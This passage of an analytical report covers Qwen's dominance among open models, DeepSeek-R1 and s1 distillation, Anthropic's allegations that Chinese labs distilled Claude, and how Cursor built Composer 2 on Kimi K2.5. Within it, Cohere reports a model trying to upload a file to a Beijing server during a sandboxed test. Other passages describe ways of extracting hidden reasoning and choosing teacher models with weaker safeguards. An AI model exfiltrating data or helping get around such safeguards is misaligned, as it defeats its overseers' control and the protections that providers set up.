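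Llama also lost its place among hosted models, though mostly to DeepSeek. In January 2025, Meta's models processed 37.4% of the text handled by leading open models on OpenRouter. By August, no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, the only models for which OpenRouter shared data. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% in June. Qwen thus took Llama's place among people who wanted a model to modify, but not among those who wanted to rent a powerful open model, who went to DeepSeek.

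### Why developers chose Qwen

Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead as a base model to regular releases, a wide range of model sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence, according to a summary by news.baeke.info (2026). Other possible reasons are the quality of the models, the software available for them and the failure of Llama 4.

The best-supported explanation is Qwen's range of sizes. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. The following table shows the number of entries from each company.

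| Parameters | Alibaba | Meta | DeepSeek | Most downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) |
| 1–5 billion | 7 | 3 | 0 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) |
| 7–9 billion | 4 | 4 | 0 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) |
| 10–50 billion | 4 | 2 | 1 | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) |
| 50–100 billion | 3 | 5 | 1 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) |
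| 100–250 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) |
| Over 250 billion | 1 | 2 | 5 | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) |

Alibaba is the only one of the three companies with a model in every class. Its lead is greatest below 5 billion parameters, where it has eleven entries and Meta has three. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

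Small models are also more affordable to modify. Full fine-tuning typically needs 12 bytes of memory per parameter, so Qwen3-0.6B takes about 7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 84 GB, but the AQLoRA measurements showed that using a 4-bit base with an adapter reduces this to about 10 GB. A student with a gaming card can therefore try several ideas in a weekend without renting hardware.

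Small size can't fully explain Qwen's popularity, because Llama had popular small models too. Llama 4, released in the same month as Qwen3, included no successors to them. Its smallest version had 109 billion parameters, which take up about 55 GB even at 4 bits each. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU and wanted a newer model of that size could find one in Qwen3 but not in Llama. No Llama 4 model appears in any of the seven lists.

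Llama's decline began before Llama 4 was released, and it had already been losing derivatives to Qwen2.5 for months. Llama 4's weak reception better explains why Meta failed to recover and why Qwen's lead kept growing through 2025.

Frequent releases weren't enough to win adoption either. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Mistral kept releasing models, but Lambert and Brand found that adoption of both stagnated relative to Qwen. Alibaba released models regularly, but it also released more of them. By August 2026 it had released more than 460 open models, according to TNW.

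The evidence that Qwen's licence drove its rise is weaker than Hugging Face's explanation suggests. Llama reached 44% of new derivatives under Meta's restrictive terms, and Mistral's early models lost their lead despite having an Apache licence. Permissive licences are also common among Qwen's Chinese rivals. They cover more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). The Apache licence probably helped Qwen with companies whose lawyers disliked Llama's conditions, but it doesn't distinguish Qwen from other Chinese models.

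*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives quality as the primary reason Chinese models spread. They had been the smartest open models on most benchmarks for over a year. This helps explain why Chinese models overtook American ones, but less why Qwen in particular did so well. DeepSeek V3 was the Chinese model that passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Such rankings also compare each region's strongest model, usually a very large one, so they are weak evidence about the small models that most people customise. Qwen's small models may well have been better than their rivals, but a fair test would compare models of the same size.

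Software support is both a cause and a result of a model's popularity. Qwen4-35B-A3B has an unusual architecture, yet TechNode listed support from five widely used programs for running models on the day of its release. Unsloth's quantised copy, *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, was on the Hub within a day. The Hub's page for Qwen's original provides instructions to paste into a coding agent, which will fine-tune the model on the user's data and upload the result. Similar tools exist for other families, but programmers have most reason to support the models that people already use, which makes it easier for Qwen to keep its lead than it was to gain it.

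### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, are as well known as Qwen but have far fewer derivatives. In February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, leaving about 1% for all other Chinese developers combined.

Qwen became the most common base model mainly because of the sizes it comes in. 华尔街见闻 reports from Hugging Face's summer survey that the newer models from Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu are mostly large, whereas Qwen covers the whole range. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning at 12 bytes per parameter would need about 8 TB of memory, or roughly a hundred 80 GB GPUs. Adapters and quantisation greatly reduce this, but fine-tuning R1 still requires a server that few individuals own.

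According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face attributes the emphasis on large models to better quantisation tools, which now bring such models to local machines sooner, so a laboratory no longer needs to start with small ones and work up. That may be true for people who only want to run a model, but these tools haven't yet made large models easy to retrain.

Counting derivatives understates the importance of these companies. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, the one size class where Qwen had no significant lead. Interconnects considers such models crucial to American start-ups that want to train a near-frontier model for their own product.

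DeepSeek has also used Qwen to reach people with less powerful computers. One of the models it made by distilling R1 into Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter version, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1.

### What Alibaba gains

Alibaba earns nothing directly from model downloads, but it runs a large cloud business. When it launched Qwen3, it offered the weights free and announced paid API access through Model Studio, its platform for building AI applications. A company can try Qwen on its own computers and later pay Alibaba to run the same model, or a larger one, at scale. Rai reports that Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, where many rivals have less reach.

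Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. An Apache-licensed model brings Alibaba no exclusive business, since any cloud company can host it and undercut Alibaba's price. Open weights are most useful to Alibaba if customers learn to trust the Qwen name and then buy something that only Alibaba sells.

Qwen's popularity also gives Alibaba influence over the software that developers use to run models. Qwen4-35B-A3B combines two ways of reducing the memory needed for long texts, and it can take in more than a million tokens. Programs that run models need new code for each such design. Because Qwen has so many users, outside programmers have good reason to write that code quickly, and other developers can then adopt Alibaba's technical choices with little extra work. A small laboratory with the same ideas might wait months for support.

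Alibaba also gets work it doesn't have to pay for. Outsiders made nearly all the GGUF copies of its models, and others find bugs, add languages and publish training methods that Alibaba can study. DeepSeek's distilled models showed what a Qwen base could do with better reasoning data. But the Apache licence doesn't require anyone to share improvements, and companies that fine-tune Qwen for commercial products often keep the results private. Alibaba therefore sees many hobby and research projects but few of the most valuable commercial ones.

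### Closed flagships and paid licences

The better an open model is, the less reason customers have to pay for a closed one. Alibaba has been inconsistent about releasing the weights of its flagship models. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* noted in 2025 that Qwen3-Max was closed. Alibaba then published the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen4-Max is closed again, which Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts with earlier Qwen flagships.

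Alibaba has also made some of its licences more restrictive. In mid-August, eWeek (2026) reported that Alibaba had released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under the Apache licence but attached restrictions to the much larger Max version. Later in August, The Next Web (2026) reported that another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had Alibaba's own "qwen-community" licence, and that Alibaba wanted to charge its largest commercial users. It can only charge for new models, because Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights. Companies that use Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 under that licence can continue without paying.

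Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, isn't expensive. Stan gives its price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost at launch. But most customers would rent a model with 2.4 trillion parameters rather than run it themselves, and keeping the weights closed ensures that they rent it from Alibaba.

Qwen probably loses few derivatives because of this. Hardly anyone could retrain a model of that size, and only one of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters is a Qwen model. The loss is more likely to come from start-ups that need a large base model. They can turn to DeepSeek or Moonshot, and some already have.

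Several Qwen executives resigned in early 2026, including Lin Junyang, who had led the development of Qwen3.5, and some observers worried that Alibaba would turn away from open models. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Alibaba's open releases also depend on the Chinese government, which has considered limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

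### How durable a lead is

Rai describes model families as self-reinforcing, because more users lead to more derivatives, which attract further users. Much of the attraction is saved effort. Someone choosing a base for a customer-service model will find Qwen copies in every common format, training scripts that other people have tested on it and forum posts explaining the error messages. With an obscure base, they may have to solve each problem themselves.

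Researchers add to this effect because it is easiest to compare a new training method with earlier results on the same base model. Thinking Machines ran its LoRA experiments on Llama and Qwen, and Hitit and colleagues used the same two families to test merging. Each such study gives the next researcher another reason to use them. Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, calls Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers.

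Yet these habits tie people more tightly to a particular model than to its maker. An adapter trained for Qwen2.5-7B won't work on Qwen3-8B, so anyone who wants the newer model has to train again. Scripts and experience carry over within a model family, but switching to another company's model when retraining anyway takes only a little more work, so rivals have a chance to win users with each new generation.

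Only nine months after Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44%, Qwen's had settled at 40% or more. Mistral had lost its lead even faster. But people kept using existing models for much longer. According to Interconnects, Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family at the start of 2026, although Meta no longer updated or supported it. It also made up about 10% of new derivatives throughout the year to March 2026. In May, Llama 3.1 8B had more cumulative downloads than any Qwen model of similar size, partly because it was released earlier.

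Interconnects expects Qwen's advantage to take a year or more to unwind. That seems right for downloads, since people can keep downloading old models for years. Llama's experience suggests that Qwen's lead in new derivatives could shrink faster if Alibaba stopped publishing small models or released them under terms that developers disliked. The December release of Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 suggests that Alibaba is doing neither for now.

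Qwen's lead is also less secure when a rival offers a good model of the same size. Meta returned in 2026 with Muse-Glimmer-30B, this time under an Apache licence. 凤凰网 reports that it had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, a modest start compared with Qwen3.5's 2.1 million in two weeks. OpenAI has done better. By May 2026, less than a year after its release, gpt-oss-20b had nearly twice as many downloads as Qwen2.5-14B, the leading Qwen model in its size class, even though Qwen2.5-14B had been available for about a year longer.

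## DeepSeek-R1: passing reasoning ability to smaller models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering, along with six smaller Qwen and Llama models distilled from it. The Qwen version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size had scored 26.7%.

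AIME 2024 has long been too easy for leading models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. But developers still use distillation to make small models, and in 2026 Anthropic accused most of China's best-known AI developers of using it to copy Claude, its closed model.

### How R1 and its students learned to reason

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had trained only to predict text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded attempts that reached the correct answer in the required format, and ignored the reasoning in between. Training then compared each attempt with the others:

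A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. The result, A_i, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose four attempts earn 1 and twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

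Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Its writing also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), an intermediate version of R1 wrote candidate answers for this set, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with data on other tasks. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

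DeepSeek fine-tuned the six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples were reasoning traces, the worked solutions a reasoning model writes before its final answer. This method corrects the student model at every token of the solution, whereas the reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero gave one score for an entire attempt, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

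DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, but the distilled version did better. A small model seldom solves hard problems by chance, so many of its groups of attempts contain nothing to reward, whereas distillation trains it on full solutions to those problems. The comparison suggests that a developer with a strong teacher available should start with distillation. It doesn't prove that reinforcement learning fails on small models, because the result depends on the choice of problems and the length of training.

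Distillation closed 86% of the gap between Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model and R1 on AIME 2024, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. One possible reason is that traces pass on ways of working through a problem better than they pass on facts.

### s1 and other cheap replications

Researchers soon found that far fewer examples could produce much of the improvement. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each, and then cut the set to 1,000. They chose most of the 1,000 from questions that neither of two Qwen models could solve, covering many subjects and favouring questions with long traces.

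Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers raised it to 56.7% by blocking the marker that ends the model's reasoning and adding the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its answer. Gemini, the teacher model, scored 60.0%.

The seven GPU hours don't include generating and filtering the 59,000 traces, or the far greater computing power Alibaba and Google had already used to train Qwen and Gemini.

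Other groups published similar models at about the same time. The table shows the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. All the models except R1 have 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Teacher | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
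| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | None | More than 800,000 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. The 20-point gap between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B is less likely to be chance. The choice of teacher probably explains much of it, since both models used 17,000 examples, but Bespoke-32B learned from R1 and Sky-T1 learned from a weaker model that itself scored 50.0%.

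### Taught or drawn out?

Seven GPU hours seems too little to teach a model competition mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen a great deal of reasoning in the trillions of tokens of its original training, and that their 1,000 examples only activated an ability it already had. Two of their results support this. First, training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU hours but raised the score only to 53.3%, from 50.0% with the selected 1,000. If the model were learning mathematics from the examples, 59 times as many should have raised its score by more. Second, only 53.6% of the selected traces reached a correct answer. The model could learn to work at length and check itself from such traces, but it could hardly learn reliable mathematics from solutions that are wrong nearly half the time.

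*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights, but it relies on the same s1 model, so it isn't independent evidence. R1-Zero provides better support because it learned to reason from scores alone, without worked solutions. Guo and colleagues similarly explain that V3-Base had been trained on so much mathematics and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones.

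Other results are hard to explain if the examples only activated an existing ability. A different set of 1,000 examples, chosen only for variety of subject, left the AIME score at its starting point of 26.7%, while a random 1,000 raised it to 36.7%. If any examples could activate the ability, the choice should have mattered less. The researchers also ran the original Qwen model 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, but it still scored lower than s1. Qwen's lower score therefore wasn't due to occasional mistakes on problems it usually got right, although it may have reached some correct answers too rarely for them to win the vote.

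DeepSeek's distilled model scored 16 points higher than s1 but was trained on 800 times as many examples. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether a model trained on 1,000 examples, as s1 was, could do as well.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Qwen already had most of the mathematics, and a small, well-chosen set of examples trained it to apply that mathematics step by step. Further improvement seems to take a better teacher model or many more examples, which looks more like teaching new skills. A cleaner test would be to collect problems that the base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts, then check whether the distilled model solves them reliably.

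If reasoning is mostly latent in base models, a company that publishes a strong one has already published most of the reasoning ability, and keeping competitors from using a closed teacher model achieves little. If student models learn reasoning mainly from their teachers, access to good teachers matters a great deal.

### Distillation since R1

The s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the resulting s1.1 models, which are built on several sizes of Qwen. The change also made the work easier to repeat, because R1's weights are public and DeepSeek can't hide its traces. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning to users, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (early 2026).

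A student model trained on finished traces learns only from the teacher's path through each problem, so when it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, while the teacher scores every token. Training then covers the student's own mistakes and provides much more feedback than a single score for the final answer.

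Interconnects notes that the usual form of this method needs an open-weight teacher, because closed APIs don't provide the information required to match the teacher's probabilities. A developer can still ask a closed model to grade a student's answers, but this gives coarser feedback.

Distillation doesn't always work, and researchers have often seen a new teacher's outputs make a student worse. But a student can also surpass its teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling early versions of Opus into Sonnet.

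### Allegations of copying closed models

DeepSeek owned R1 and openly described how it had used the model as a teacher. Companies object when competitors use their closed models this way, and their terms of service generally forbid it. When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. According to Interconnects, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used tricks to get hidden reasoning traces from its API.

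In DeepSeek's R1 paper, Guo and colleagues give a different account, writing that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding text from other models. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They also say they generated R1's first reasoning examples with R1-Zero, then had people and DeepSeek's own V3 model rewrite them. Outsiders can't confirm this without the training data, which DeepSeek hasn't published.

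Anthropic made much more detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell access to in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

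Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large language model. The other two companies' exchanges might have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a difference in the later stages of training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model, had 20 billion tokens. Even so, Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' progress. Their best models need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and a developer can't get those attempts from Claude.

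The alleged scale then grew sharply. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five. The last column below gives the daily average for each, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
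| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was twelve times as large as DeepSeek's in total, but its daily average was only about twice as high. If Anthropic's attribution is right, DeepSeek's figure also means that its use can no longer be called negligible, as it was in February.

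Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Of the other two companies, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying recorded Claude conversations and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company.

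### What the evidence supports

Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own servers, but its claims about who sent them are inferences. These are detailed, though Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. It also has reasons to emphasise the threat, since it competes with these companies and supports the US chip controls that restrict them.

The effect on the Chinese models is even harder to establish. An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of one set of 3 million exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. It also says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released its first Qwen3.5 models in February, so the 151 million exchanges from May to July can't have helped to train them. Any distillation into Qwen 3.5 must have used earlier exchanges or involved later models in that series.

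Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a response from the accused companies. DeepSeek's account of its training data covers R1 and V3 and doesn't address the 2026 allegations.

### Anthropic's defences

By September, Anthropic had started showing summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. It had also restricted how new API accounts could edit earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. It had begun asking the users of suspicious accounts to verify their identity as well.

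On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced stronger measures against distillation. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range expressed as a ratio. 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026) adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and estimated its false alarm rate at below 0.1%.

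These percentages cover only the extraction that Anthropic can detect, and distillers have an incentive to look for methods it can't. The range is also wide. A 90% reduction in Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, close to the total that caused alarm in February, while a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. Either would be more than enough for a project like s1, which needed 1,000 good traces, but might not be enough for a developer trying to keep up with the best closed models.

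Developers can also switch to a different teacher model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. In November, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had made a similar switch after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. One company's defences may therefore do little to stop distillation unless other companies adopt them too.

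### Delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

Reuters also reported that the defences were slowing Chinese developers down (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters it was late. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

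A new US chip rule, in force since 19 November, may cause further delays. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that a supplier now needs an export licence if a foreign data centre provides Chinese companies with the computing power of more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The source who blamed the safeguards said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

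Kimi K4 is a different case because its delay is only a forecast, and the reported cause is chips rather than distillation. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

If the source is right about GLM-5.5, distillation mattered more to Z.ai than Interconnects' February analysis suggests. But a model four times the size of Z.ai's previous ones could easily be late for other reasons. Z.ai also kept releasing models, publishing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

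### Down to small models and across companies

The evidence that large models can pass reasoning ability to smaller ones is strong, because anyone can download DeepSeek's distilled models and test them. The 32-billion-parameter version achieved 91% of R1's AIME score with about a twentieth of the parameters, and it fits on a consumer graphics card once quantised. It kept less of R1's advantage on science questions. DeepSeek also needed a capable small model from Alibaba to start with.

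Ability can also move between companies cheaply, at least up to a point. For s1, a group of mostly academic researchers used a Google model to improve an Alibaba model in under half an hour of training. Once DeepSeek had published R1, closed companies could no longer prevent such transfers by hiding their own models' reasoning traces, because R1 was a good enough teacher and nobody could withdraw it. Anthropic warns that a teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, while some unintended traits can.

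It is much less certain how far distillation lets a company catch up with the best closed models. Copying answers can save a developer months of work on a particular skill, but the developer still has to train a large base model and run its own reinforcement learning, both of which require chips. Interconnects therefore expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation.

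## Cursor's Composer and other products built on Chinese models

In March 2026, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code inside Cursor's code editor. More than a million people were using the editor every day, according to the investor Tunguz. Cursor's launch post didn't mention that the company had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot in China, but a developer found out within hours.

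Cursor later published a technical report on how it trained Composer 2. Few companies that build on Chinese weights reveal so much, so Composer 2 is a good case for studying what a company can add to a model it downloaded, and whether the company ends up stronger or more dependent on its supplier.

### How the base came to light

The developer, who goes by Fynn, noticed that a response from Cursor's API contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot employees then tested Composer 2's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the employees publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell about the licence and payment.

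In a friendlier statement on 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an "authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open models. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that another Cursor co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss".

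Cursor was more open when it launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May, naming Kimi K2.5 as the base in its announcement, according to Digital Applied (2026). But if Cursor had renamed one identifier in March, the tokeniser might have been the only outward clue to the base model. Other companies may well sell products whose Chinese base models nobody has noticed.

### What Cursor added

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on predicting Cursor's own code, programming knowledge and keeping track of a changing state. It also considered how efficiently they ran. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

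Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, using the same next-token training that had produced the model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this continued pretraining. Cursor did most of it on passages of 32,000 tokens, then used passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large codebases, and finished with a little fine-tuning on coding tasks.

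To check that extra pretraining would improve the results of later reinforcement learning on its Chinese base model, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on another Chinese model, one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining and then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned afterwards.

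Cursor then trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, giving it the same tools for editing files, running commands and searching that it would have in the product. The method resembles the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but the rewards favoured concise code and good style as well as correct answers, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model began putting long chains of reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add a reward to discourage it.

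Cursor also dropped the division by the standard deviation from DeepSeek's formula for comparing attempts. Suppose all the attempts at a task are correct, but half get a reward of 0.99 and half get 0.97 because some took longer. The standard deviation is 0.01, so DeepSeek's formula gives scores of +1 and −1, and a trivial difference has a strong effect on training. Without the division, the scores are +0.01 and −0.01.

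Cursor found that reinforcement learning improved both Composer 2's average attempt and its best of several attempts on tasks kept out of training. If the training had only made the model more consistent, the average would have improved but the best of several would not. This suggests that Composer 2 learned to solve some problems it would rarely or never have solved before.

Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If both figures are right, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 2.3 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's original GPT-4.

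By the usual rule, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so Moonshot's share of the computing corresponds to about 30 trillion tokens and Cursor's would correspond to 90 trillion. Cursor is unlikely to have had that much code, so most of its computing probably went into reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate long attempts before learning from them. An operation spent this way doesn't necessarily add as much ability as one spent on pretraining, so Robinson's figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor.

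### Composer 2 compared with Kimi K2.5

Cursor tested Composer 2, its base model and several closed models on three sets of coding tasks. In SWE-bench Multilingual, models fix bugs in public software projects, and in Terminal-Bench, they complete tasks at a computer's command line. Cursor made the third, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. CursorBench tasks have shorter, vaguer instructions and need a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with fewer than 11 for SWE-bench Multilingual.

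| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, Cursor's test | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it led by 8.6 points in Cursor's own test, but by only 0.7 points when compared with the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor ran both models with its own tools, which Composer 2, unlike Kimi, had been trained to use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual as similar.

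Composer 2 leads Kimi by at least 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench, so Cursor did more than teach Kimi to use its editor. But the gain was greatest on the tasks that most resembled the training. Cursor argues that CursorBench is also the best guide to real work, because public tests have leaked into many models' training data. That criticism is fair, but outsiders can't run CursorBench, and Cursor both wrote the test and sells the model.

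Composer 2 performed nearly as well as the leading closed models of March 2026 at about an eighth of the price, by Tunguz's estimate. This mattered more to Cursor's customers than how much of the model's ability came from Moonshot.

### Moonshot's licence

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. According to BestHub, the licence requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. BestHub argues that Cursor must have exceeded the revenue threshold because investors valued it at $29.3 billion. A company valued that highly very probably had more than $20 million in revenue, though the valuation doesn't prove it.

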